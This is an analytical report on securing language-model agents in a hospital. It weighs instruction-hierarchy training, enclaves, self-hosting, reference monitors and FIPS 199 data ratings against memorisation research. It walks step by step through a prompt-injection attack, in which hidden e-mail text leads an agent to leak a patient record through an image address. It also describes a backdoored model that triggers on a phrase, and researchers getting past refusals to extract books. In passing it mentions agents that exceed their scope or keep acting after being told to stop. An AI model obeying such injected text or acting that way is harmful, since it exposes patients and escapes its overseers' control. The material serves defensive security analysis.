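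The trained model, GPT-5 Mini-R, improved on most tests of conflicting instructions. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 when the developer and the user disagreed, but stayed at 0.86 when the system message and the developer disagreed. OpenAI reports that the improvement carries over to new attacks and situations. This is the most important claim in the laboratories' case because, if it is right, developers don't have to anticipate every trick. But a score for how much people preferred the model's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40, although OpenAI lists this under "No capability regressions".

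The model also resisted prompt injection better on two benchmarks. OpenAI describes its internal benchmark as static, which suggests that it uses a fixed set of attacks. The result is useful evidence about attackers who reuse known tricks, but it can't settle the conjecture that persistent attackers will always get through, because they would study the new model and change their approach.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, also describe progress. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but did worse than the company's more capable models on general tests of behaviour. Newer versions are not better at everything. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses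 to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A hospital that relied on a model's training would need to repeat its tests whenever it changed models, including when it switched to a cheaper one.

The laboratories don't claim that training is enough. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service employee whom callers constantly try to deceive. A sensible company trains that employee and also caps the refunds they can give. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT pass on secrets from a conversation fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. For the rest, a separate mechanism detects when the model is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and either blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it.

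OpenAI gives a good reason for this caution, which is that the most effective attacks now resemble ordinary deception and can be as hard to recognise as a lie. Its example is a friendly e-mail about restructuring that asks the reader's AI assistant to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests in 2025. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist such tricks better than a person, but adds that using one may not always be feasible or worth the cost.

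The companies' reasons for monitoring customers also weaken their case for relying on the model. Anthropic says it retains data partly because of the risk of "autonomous misbehavior" by its most capable models, and OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. If the companies want to watch for this behavior, a hospital has reason to watch for it too.

Training could be the main safeguard for design C only if the model failed very rarely against attackers who adapt to it, and if the hospital could tolerate the remaining failures. The hospital's software would also have to label every source correctly. A programmer who pasted incoming e-mails into the user's message would give a stranger's instructions the same rank as a clerk's. Design A depends much less on the model's training because the model has no tools for an attacker to misuse.

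### The facts in dispute

Three positions favour conditional trust, based respectively on the environment, the supplier or site, and the model's training. Government agencies that would limit agents to low-risk work oppose them, as do researchers who would treat every model as an untrusted process. Much of the disagreement among these five views is about facts that a hospital could investigate.

1. Who is likely to attack? Zero retention limits what a thief could find at the provider, but it does nothing about a stranger who e-mails the agent. A reference monitor is designed for the stranger, and is little help if the provider mishandles what it receives.
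2. How much harm would a failure cause? The agencies' rule works only if people can recognise low-risk tasks in advance. The laboratories accept that some attacks will succeed, which makes sense only where the damage is tolerable.
3. What remains after the model has answered? Shumailov and colleagues require that nothing does. Commercial terms allow for caches, logs and flagged conversations, and a fine-tuned model may keep some of its training text.
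4. Can the hospital find out where the model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it? This matters a great deal to anyone who runs downloaded weights or uses a model as a neutral third party. Those who treat the model as an untrusted process expect their safeguards to hold even if it contains a backdoor.
5. Can training withstand an attacker who keeps trying? The laboratories have evidence that it stops many attacks. Their critics expect it to fail eventually, and the agencies doubt that existing tests could tell the hospital who is right.
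6. Can the model do useful work within narrow limits? A sealed environment needs a short list of possible answers, and a monitor needs a policy that somebody can write down. If the hospital's tasks need more freedom than that, more will depend on how the model behaves.
7. Can a distant computer prove what it is running? The sealed environment depends on such proof, unless the parties simply trust its host. A hospital that sends letters to a provider under contract has mostly the provider's word and its auditors' reports.

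## Which adversary each safeguard stops

People who disagree about trusting a model often have different adversaries in mind. Shumailov and colleagues want privacy even from whoever runs the model's environment, whereas Hempel and colleagues assume the provider won't help an attacker. A safeguard that works well against the adversary its designers chose can be useless to a hospital worried about a different one.

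There is a dispute about whether secure hardware should stop an attacker with physical access. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read its memory. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest enclaves. The attacker has to fit a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard and take over the core of the operating system. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD takes the same view. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

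The dispute is about whether customers should expect protection from someone with physical access to the machine, not about whether the attack works. Intel's answer may satisfy a hospital that trusts its provider's guards and worries about remote break-ins, but it can't satisfy one that distrusts the provider itself, because the provider controls the building.

### Seven sources of harm

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by their access, from members of the public, who can only send prompts, to insiders, who can read the logs. The hospital needs a slightly different list, because this one has no separate entry for physical access and every entry involves an attacker.

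1. A curious or legally compelled provider reads what its customers send, for its own purposes or because a court or government demands it.
2. An intruder breaks into the computers that run the model. These usually belong to the provider, but they belong to the hospital if it runs the model itself.
3. The author of hostile content writes something that the model will read, such as a referral letter with a hidden instruction.
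4. Another user, or another tenant (a customer whose software runs on the same hardware), sees data that belong to someone else.
5. A supplier delivers weights or code that somebody has tampered with, whether or not the supplier knows.
6. Someone with physical access to the server, such as a technician or a thief, copies or alters what is on it.
7. The model exceeds its scope with no attacker involved, like the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

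The two kinds of provider in the first entry behave differently. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes an "honest-but-curious" provider, which reads whatever it can but otherwise follows the agreed procedure, because customers would leave if they caught it cheating. That reasoning is weaker for a provider under a court order, which may have to comply even if customers would leave.

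One person can also be several of these adversaries in turn. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts by sending prompts, then plants text on a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it and uses the agent's behaviour to gain more access.

Guidance that combines these adversaries can mislead readers. FINOS lists poor controls at the provider, memorised training data, prompt attacks and leakage between users under a single risk. A bank that treated them as one problem might sign a better contract with its provider and consider the problem solved, although the contract would not stop a malicious prompt.

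### The safeguards compared

The marks in this table are judgements, not measurements. "Stops" means that the safeguard prevents the harm if it works as intended. "Reduces" means that some of the harm remains possible even then.

| Safeguard | Provider | Intruder | Hostile content | Other user or tenant | Tampered supply | Physical access | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-retention contract | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing |
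| Self-hosting | Stops | Does nothing | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Attested enclave | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing |
| Differentially private training | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing |
| Signed weights | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing |
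| Blocked outbound traffic | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces |
| Reference monitor | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces |
| Human approval | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces |

Only one of the table's 56 cells is marked "stops". The same three safeguards are the only ones that help against hostile content and against a model that exceeds its scope. They work by limiting reliance on the model, and none of them does anything about the provider. The three safeguards that help against the provider limit its access to the data, so a hospital worried about both kinds of adversary needs safeguards from both groups.

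Several of the marks are open to argument.

- A no-retention contract leaves less for an intruder or a thief to find, and less stored text that could reach another customer by mistake. The provider still handles each letter while the model reads it, and a court can order the provider to start keeping copies.
- Self-hosting stops the provider only if the software really does keep everything on site. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, can also pass prompts on to models in the cloud, as Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, mention. Strangers no longer share the hospital's machine, but its own departments may still share a model.
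- An enclave should keep out an intruder who has taken over the machine's operating system, but not one who breaks into the program running inside it. It separates tenants on the same hardware, though not people who use the same application. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that enclaves are designed against attacks by software, so customers still have to trust the provider to guard the hardware. Physical attackers have a harder job, since they need special equipment and control of the operating system. But if they extract the key that signs attestations, the guarantees collapse completely, according to *πCreds* (2026).
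- Differentially private training limits how much any single training record can change the weights. Someone who steals or questions the hospital's fine-tuned model then learns little about any one letter. The method does nothing for letters in prompts or search results, and Natanzi and Tang warn that a defence against memorisation won't fix retrieval that shows users too much.
- Signed weights carry a digital signature that reveals any later change to the file. The hospital can catch an intruder who replaces the model, if the check runs somewhere the intruder can't switch it off. It can't catch an intruder who only copies patient data, or a supplier who tampers with the weights before signing them.
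- Blocked outbound traffic prevents harm that depends on data leaving. It can't prevent a bad summary or a cancelled appointment, and a hospital with a hosted model has to make an exception for the provider.
- A reference monitor refuses forbidden actions, including those requested by an intruder who has altered the model's replies. Permitted actions can still do harm, and the monitor has no control over what the provider does with the text it receives.
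- Human approval helps as long as the person notices the problem, which becomes less likely after a few hundred routine bookings. It does nothing about another user's searches if nobody has to approve them.

Self-hosting is rated "does nothing" against an intruder because it replaces the provider's computers with the hospital's own, which an intruder can also break into. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats and defences drawn from 198 works, finds that insiders threaten both self-hosted and cloud systems. A cloud provider's staff add to the danger because the customer can't see or control who has access, although the provider also has firewalls and other protections ready to switch on.

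Many people who run their own models protect them badly. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach it over a network can use it or delete its models. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but following common set-up instructions opens it to the network. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for Ollama servers almost every day for a year and found them at 152,137 addresses. On the first day 10,473 responded, and on the last day 16,059 did. For five known vulnerabilities, the vulnerable version was upgraded in place at between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running it.

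The total counts addresses rather than organisations, and over a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, so it is a poor measure of how many institutions were careless. The scans also couldn't detect servers behind a firewall, where a hospital's should be. They do show how easily a model meant for local use can become publicly accessible.

Attackers are looking for these servers. Elzer and colleagues put four decoys online that imitated Ollama, and in 84 days recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most only checked what was there, but some tried to run their own code, install software for mining cryptocurrency or inject prompts. The decoys had no model or patient data behind them, so we can't tell from the experiment how often such attacks succeed against real servers.

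### Self-hosting against prompt injection

Suppose the hospital reads about prompt injection and responds by moving design C's model onto its own computers. An attack could then go as follows.

1. A stranger e-mails the hospital. Hidden text in the message tells the agent to find a patient's record and display a picture from the stranger's website, with the record written into the picture's web address.
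2. The hospital's mail server accepts the message, because a hospital has to accept mail from outside.
3. The agent puts the message into its prompt, and the local model reads the same words that a hosted model would have read.
4. The model follows the instruction. It searches the records and includes the picture's address in its answer.
5. A clerk opens the answer. The clerk's computer requests the picture, and the request carries the record to the stranger.

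The provider has no part in any of these steps. Moving the model changed who owned the computer in step 3, and nothing else.

PromptArmor's *Local Models Do Not Stop Data Exfiltration* describes a real weakness of this kind in Ollama's chat window. The window displayed raw HTML, the code of web pages, from the model's output, which could trigger network requests that carried data away. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding such problems, but it is hard to dispute its main point that the same thing would have happened wherever the model ran.

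A monitor could break the chain at step 4 by refusing record searches while a stranger's e-mail is in the prompt. Blocking outbound traffic could break it at step 5, but the block would have to cover the clerk's computer as well as the server. Self-hosting makes blocking easier because the model no longer needs a connection to a provider, but the hospital would benefit only if it then closed that connection.

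### What an audit of a local agent found

The software around a local model can be vulnerable even when the model behaves well. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. They focused on its runtime, the code that assembles prompts, interprets the model's output, starts tools, writes to memory and checks permissions. The runtime has all the privileges of the person who launched it and no internal barrier to contain a fault in one part.

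Zhang and colleagues started with all 602 security advisories published for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May 2026. An advisory is a public notice of a flaw. They dropped 130 because they couldn't recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and another 26 because the fix involved no code that their tools could scan. That left 446, with these severity ratings from the advisories themselves:

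| Severity | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Critical | 12 |
| High | 134 |
| Medium | 250 |
| Low | 50 |

The largest group was 77 authorisation bypasses, in which someone gets around a check on what they may do. Another 31 flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and 30 let an attacker add their own commands to those the agent runs.

They then tested whether automatic scanners could find such flaws. Using the 229 advisories published before April, they wrote 47 rules for the scanner Semgrep and 30 for another, CodeQL, and tried them on the 217 later advisories. Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% with its standard rules to 66.8% with the new rules added, and CodeQL's rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous, since a warning anywhere in a file the fix had changed counted as a detection.

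The scanners did much worse on a recent version of the complete program. One produced 3,473 warnings and the other 3,756, and a single reviewer checked 25 from each. Only three in each batch, or 12%, matched the flaw the rule described. Zhang and colleagues spread the sample across rules, so 12% of the totals is not a sound estimate of how many flaws remain. A hospital's IT department could still expect to spend most of its review time on false alarms.

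The advisories are better evidence than the scanner results. They document hundreds of flaws, found in about fifteen weeks, in code that stands between a model and everything its user can reach. Changing the model or where it runs would not have fixed them. But Zhang and colleagues did not audit a hosted agent for comparison, so their count can't show that local agents are worse. OpenClaw also has far broader powers than a booking agent needs, and more people look for flaws in a popular project.

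Some of these flaws also affect the reference monitor. The audit discusses permission checks that run only after the action, which fail the requirement to mediate every request. If the hospital used the runtime's own permission checks as its monitor, it would inherit any flaws in them.

### An enclave against a tampered model

A hospital might also rent an enclave because it fears that somebody has tampered with an open-weight model. Suppose the tampered model sorts referral letters correctly, except that it marks any letter containing a certain phrase as routine. A virus scanner would not detect this, because the tampering adds no malicious software. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) distinguishes attacks like this, which change the model's behaviour, from ordinary supply-chain attacks, which add malicious software.

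The hospital downloads the tampered file and computes its hash, a short value that changes if the file does. It then sends the file to the enclave. The hardware hashes what it has loaded, including the weights if the engineers set it up that way, and signs the result. The hospital checks the signature and compares the two hashes, which match because both come from the same tampered file. The model then reads the letters in an area that the operator can't inspect, and marks some urgent ones as routine.

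The attestation in this example accurately identifies the model, but someone still has to decide which models deserve approval. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) likewise says that when a method ties an encrypted connection to an attested enclave, the application still has to define the approved software and models.

More elaborate attestations have the same limit. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) links signed statements about the model, the inputs and the answer into a chain that becomes invalid if anyone later changes the model or an input. This would expose a provider or intruder who swapped in a different model after the hospital had approved one, but it would not detect a model that was bad from the start.

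*Attestable Audits* (2025) comes closer to what the hospital wants. It runs a set of tests on a model inside an enclave and produces a signed statement that links the model's hash to its score. A user can later verify that the model they are using is the one that received the score. But the tests would reveal the hidden phrase only if they included it. The hospital would do better to investigate where the weights came from and have a clinician read a random sample of the letters marked routine.

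## How critical the data are

The usual standard for rating data is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), better known as FIPS 199, which grades information by the harm that would follow if its security failed. U.S. federal agencies must use it for everything except national security systems, and anyone else may adopt it. NIST lists no later revision.

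### The FIPS 199 formula

The standard defines three ways security can fail. Confidentiality fails when somebody discloses information without authorisation, integrity when somebody modifies or destroys it without authorisation, and availability when people can't get at the information or the system when they need it. The organisation picks an impact level for each.

| Impact | Effect on the organisation's work | Harm to people |
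|---|---|---|
| Low | Main functions continue, noticeably less well | Minor |
| Moderate | Main functions continue, significantly less well | Significant, but not life-threatening |
| High | At least one main function stops | Death or life-threatening injury |

The levels also cover damage to assets and financial loss, and any one of these effects is enough to justify a level. The result is a security category, SC, with three parts:

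SC(information type) = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Confidentiality is the only objective that can also be rated "not applicable". NIST's example is public information on a web server, which has no confidentiality to protect but rates moderate for integrity and availability.

A system usually holds several types of information, so for each part it takes the highest rating among them. If a purchasing system holds contract information rated (moderate, moderate, low) and routine administrative information rated (low, low, low), the system is rated (moderate, moderate, low). NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) then takes the highest of the three parts as the level of the whole system, and that level determines the minimum security controls. NIST reasons that one kind of failure usually leads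 to another. For example, an intruder who can alter a password file will soon be able to read everything else.

The rating measures only how bad a failure would be. NIST expects organisations to consider separately how likely a failure is, using what they know about threats and weaknesses.

### Rating the hospital's data

The ratings below are judgements, and another hospital could defend different ones.

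| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming referral letters | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Patient records | High | High | High |
| Appointment calendar | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Someone could lose a job or a marriage over a leaked referral letter, which is significant harm but rarely a threat to life. An altered letter is more dangerous, because a clinician who doesn't see that a patient is allergic to a drug may prescribe it. If a letter goes missing, the general practitioner can send it again.

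The records rate high on every measure. Emergency staff need them immediately, and a leak of the whole collection could cause a major financial loss. It could also reveal the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

A hurried manager might rate the calendar too low. It shows which patient is going to which clinic, and a wrong entry can delay treatment. If it also schedules chemotherapy, its integrity rating should probably be high.

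Design A handles only letters, so it is rated (moderate, high, moderate). Design C searches the records and is rated high on all three parts. Design B learns from years of past letters, and such a large collection arguably deserves a higher confidentiality rating than one day's post. All three designs are therefore high-impact systems, so the hospital can't use the overall level to choose between them. The separate ratings are more useful because they show what kind of failure to worry about.

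A narrower design could have a lower rating. An agent that could see only the calendar would rate moderate, until somebody connected it to the letters. The agent's passwords and keys need a rating too, since FIPS 199 requires system information to be protected at the level of the most critical data on the system. In design C, that level is high.

### Where the law sets a minimum

The hospital can't remove its HIPAA duties by rating a list of clinic visits as low-risk. Under *Privacy Overlays*, a set of requirements that the US Department of Commerce publishes online, an organisation first rates health data as low, moderate or high, like other personal data. It then adds a minimum set of protections based on HIPAA, whatever the rating.

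A similar rule applies to controlled unclassified information, which is government information that isn't secret but that law or policy still protects. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft, repeats the rule that such information should never be rated below moderate for confidentiality. In both cases an organisation may add protection but may not go below the minimum.

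### From ratings to permitted tools

FIPS 199 was not written with AI in mind, and many institutions now publish their own tables of which AI tools staff may use with each class of data. These tables match for public data but differ for almost every other class.

Northwestern University's *Data Security with AI Tools*, updated in June 2026, permits any publicly available tool for public data. For data at the next level of sensitivity, staff may use only tools that the university has approved for that level, and should use them with caution. This level includes student records protected by FERPA, the US law on the privacy of education records.

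North Carolina A&T's *Securing Data In The Age of AI* puts FERPA-protected records in its most sensitive class, with health information and payment card data, and prohibits using that class of data with any generative AI tool. So a student file that is allowed in an approved tool at one university is banned from all generative AI tools at the other. The second table is not entirely clear either, because it lists "student academic records and transcripts" in the class below, and a transcript would seem to belong in both.

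Penn State also bans staff from entering information from the top two of its four levels into any AI tool, including those the university provides.

The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, grades tools as well as data, sorting the tools into public, consumer, business and enterprise categories. It expects a tool to separate customers' data more strictly as the information becomes more sensitive. Enterprise tools may also come with the agreements HIPAA requires between an organisation and the suppliers who handle its health data. This implies that a lawyer could put a client's medical history into a tool with a strong enough contract.

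The disagreement is about whether any safeguard can make an AI tool acceptable for the most sensitive data. A ban is easy to remember, and a university can work under one because much of its work involves nothing so sensitive. But nearly everything a hospital handles is health information, so if the hospital copied North Carolina A&T's rule, it would have to abandon all three designs, including the one on its own computers. Northwestern's approach is less restrictive but depends heavily on whoever approves the tools. Those people have to keep reviewing them because, as SMU's *Using AI Tools with University Data* warns, a tool approved for a class of data today may have different capabilities or requirements later.

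Anyone borrowing a table should also check whether higher numbers mean more or less sensitive data. Level 1 means public data at Northwestern and Penn State, but confidential data at North Carolina A&T.

### How language models change a rating

FIPS 199 assumes that rating all the information on a system covers the worst case, so nobody needs to rate the programs separately. That was reasonable for software that stored and moved data, but a language model can also produce information that was not on the system at the time of the rating.

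#### Combining harmless items

Some information carries no privacy risk until someone combines it with other information. The risk also depends on context. The NIST draft describes three lists of names, addresses and telephone numbers. One list is of newsletter subscribers, another is of people who have applied for retirement benefits, and the third is of undercover police officers. Classifying the lists by their fields alone would give all three the same rating.

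An entry in the hospital's calendar might read "M. Shah, Tuesday, 10:00, Clinic 4", and the hospital's public website lists Clinic 4 as the HIV clinic. A curious clerk could always have connected the two for one patient, but a model with access to both can do so for every patient on the calendar. It may do this without being asked, in the course of writing a helpful reminder.

#### Inferring what nobody wrote down

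A model can also work out facts that no document states. In April 2025, people began uploading photographs of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the location correctly. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks beyond memorisation, uses this as an example of inference from data that seem harmless, and finds that only 5.8% of published work deals with the problem.

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an assistant's messages let the recipient make such an inference. They invented ten people and gave an AI assistant a memory of 27 ordinary facts about each one, plus three records pointing to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or money trouble. These three records described activities and did not state the attribute directly. The assistant then answered a routine request, such as booking a hotel or ordering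 a meal, that it could complete without using the sensitive records.

A second language model played the recipient and guessed the sensitive attribute from only the request and the reply. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test without the sensitive records and subtracted the rate of correct guesses in that run. They ran both tests with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the assistant to protect privacy.

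| Model | Named outright, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named outright, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

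The inferred figures count an inference as successful if any of the recipient's top three guesses was right. They also include replies that named the attribute, so most of Muse Spark's 61.3% probably came from plain statements. With the privacy prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini never named the attribute, so everything that leaked came from hints. One assistant booked a room for a diabetic traveller and asked for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It could have asked only whether the room had a refrigerator.

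The privacy prompt was worth using. It reduced leakage for every model, and the share of replies that met all the user's necessary requirements fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

These rates overstate the danger of a single message, because Huang, Fu and colleagues generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. The people were also fictional, and a language model asked to guess may do better than a busy hotel clerk. But the main finding, that a model can reveal a condition without naming it, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

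Suppose design C also arranged transport for patients. It might ask the taxi firm for a seat near the door and a toilet stop on the way. A filter that searched outgoing messages for diagnoses would let this request through, even though a reader might infer the diagnosis from it. The hospital would have to rate the message's sensitivity by what a reader could infer, or keep the diagnosis from the agent that books the taxis.

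#### Retrieving files that were open by mistake

Retrieval exposes file permissions that were already wrong before the model was added. Suppose a manager saved a spreadsheet of staff sickness in a shared folder six years ago and let everyone in the hospital open it. Nobody noticed, because nobody knew where to look. If the hospital then adds an assistant that searches every file the user is allowed to open, a porter who asks about sick leave may get the spreadsheet's contents in the answer, even though the permission check worked as designed.

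Good measurements of how often this happens seem scarce, but officials are aware of the general problem. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, wants agents to receive minimal privileges instead of inheriting those of the employee who uses them. For the hospital, this could mean letting the assistant search only folders that somebody has checked and rated.

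#### Losing the label

Organisations usually attach a label to a file, for instance in its header or in the software that stores it. A summary is a new piece of text, and ordinary software doesn't copy the label to it. A letter marked "confidential: psychiatric" can become two unmarked sentences in an e-mail, and the recipient has no reason to treat them with special care.

The summary can also lose any sign of where the information came from. A claim in a stranger's e-mail looks much more reliable once it appears in a note under the hospital's logo. Information flow control is meant to prevent both losses by carrying the sources' labels over to the summary.

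### When the model writes as well as reads

The university tables above are mostly about secrecy. Northwestern, for example, defines its levels by what would happen if the data became public. That makes sense for staff who paste text into a chatbot, but it can be the wrong test when a model's output changes something.

A hospital's printed leaflet of doses for common medicines is public, so a table based only on secrecy would let any AI tool edit it. A misplaced decimal point could kill someone. Under FIPS 199, the leaflet would rate "not applicable" for confidentiality and high for integrity. NIST gives a similar example of a power plant's sensor readings, which need no confidentiality but rate high for integrity and availability.

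Integrity matters especially in medicine because the standard counts death and life-threatening injury as high impact. A false entry in a record can lead to either fairly directly, while disclosure does so only in unusual cases. The counterargument is that disclosure is permanent, whereas staff can correct a false entry, but they can do so only if they notice it. If design C's agent wrote "no known allergies" in a record, every later clinician would read it as fact, and so would the agent.

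The hospital could overlook this because FIPS 199 defines a loss of integrity as *unauthorised* modification or destruction, and the hospital has authorised its agent to write to the calendar. On a narrow reading, a wrong booking by that agent is an ordinary mistake and not a security failure. The mistake can still make a patient miss an operation, so the hospital should count errors by authorised software when it rates integrity.

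The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* classifies AI by what it may do. The tiers range from tools that only answer questions, through assistants whose recommendations need a person's approval and agents that can take limited actions on their own, to systems that coordinate work across the university with little or no human involvement. The hospital needs this kind of scale alongside its data ratings, because the same record is at much greater risk of alteration from an agent that can edit it than from one that can only read it.

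Even design A could move up that scale without any change to the software. If clerks started filing its summaries in patients' records and throwing the letters away, the model would in effect be writing the record.

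## What the model and its provider keep

Once the hospital has rated its referral letters, it still has to find out where copies end up. Checklists often merge three different cases. FINOS, for example, warns that a model may memorise sensitive data sent for inference (the ordinary use of a trained model). Inference alone can't cause this, because a model's weights change only when somebody trains it further.

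| Where the letter is | How it got there | How someone might get it out | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Pre-training (the long first stage of training, on general text) or fine-tuning | Questioning the model or examining its weights | B |
| In a prompt | A person or program submitted it | Through the answer or tool calls of that request | A, B, C |
| In storage around the model | Software saved it in a log, cache, search index or memory feature | A break-in, a court order or another user's request | A, B, C |

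In the middle row, the model itself retains nothing of the letter after the request ends, so no later user can extract it. If a later user sees the letter, either other software stored the text or somebody trained the model on it, as free services often do with their users' prompts.

### Getting training text out of a model

Researchers call it extraction when a model writes out text it has memorised. Extraction proves that the model memorised the text, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it did not, because a different prompt might have worked.

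The standard test for memorisation uses 100 tokens (words or word fragments) of known training text. The tester gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so an exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues used tests of this kind in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) and found that the model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

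An average like that says little about any particular document. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured 200 individual books in 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability p that the model would complete the window correctly from its first half:

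p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first correct token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second after seeing the first, and so on. A passage counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because to reach it the model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average over 50 tokens in a row.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost completely. It generated a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from the book's first few words.

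Companies that sell access to hosted models add safeguards against this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text when asked, but the researchers had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures don't rank them, and most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, but the Claude result shows that a model can refuse to reproduce text it has memorised.

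These studies probably overstate the danger to a single letter in a huge pre-training collection. Famous novels exist online in many copies, and *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) lists duplication among the main causes of memorisation, along with model size and length of training. Design B gives more cause for concern, because the hospital's letters would make up all of the fine-tuning data and the model might be trained on them several times.

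### What fine-tuning adds

The closest published case to design B is a Yale study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records to help with diagnosis. The models became better at diagnosis, but they also regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information from those records. That is about one item for every three records, although a few records may account for many of the items.

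Reviewers then read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of potentially sensitive information, such as family relationships and treatment details, that the standard definitions of protected health information leave out. If the hospital's software removed only names, dates and addresses from the letters before fine-tuning, these details would remain.

A high memorisation rate isn't always harmful. When Li and colleagues read 800 passages that another medical model had reproduced, 192 of them were copies of the same website disclaimer. The hospital would need someone to check what its model repeats as well as how often.

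More training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. In the medical models that Li and colleagues examined, up to 87% of the content memorised in an earlier round of training remained after later fine-tuning. A hospital that discovered a leak couldn't count on fixing it by training the model on harmless data.

Fine-tuning may bring out text that the model memorised before the hospital acquired it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced passages, some over 460 words long, from books by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had much less effect, which suggests that the passages came from pre-training.

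The paper's best-known claim, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is disputed. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the measure counts any matching run of five words and pools 100 attempts at every excerpt, so the models produce roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could match by luck, and the summary in the prompt could reveal some of the wording. Cooper says the paper lacks the control experiments needed to measure these effects. Liu and colleagues do report two controls using unrelated books, and say chance produces far less overlap than they found, but a comparison with unrelated books can't show how much of the wording a summary revealed.

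Cooper co-wrote both book studies above and so has a stake in how researchers measure extraction. The objection is still persuasive because Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports it. In tests on books by authors outside the training set, the models covered an average of 48.5% of a book, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of 50 or more. That comes to under 3% of a typical book. But for GPT-4o and *Coraline* it was 68.9%, and Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction.

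The hospital should test for memorised text after fine-tuning, since the developer's tests of the original model may no longer apply. It doesn't need to determine the percentage.

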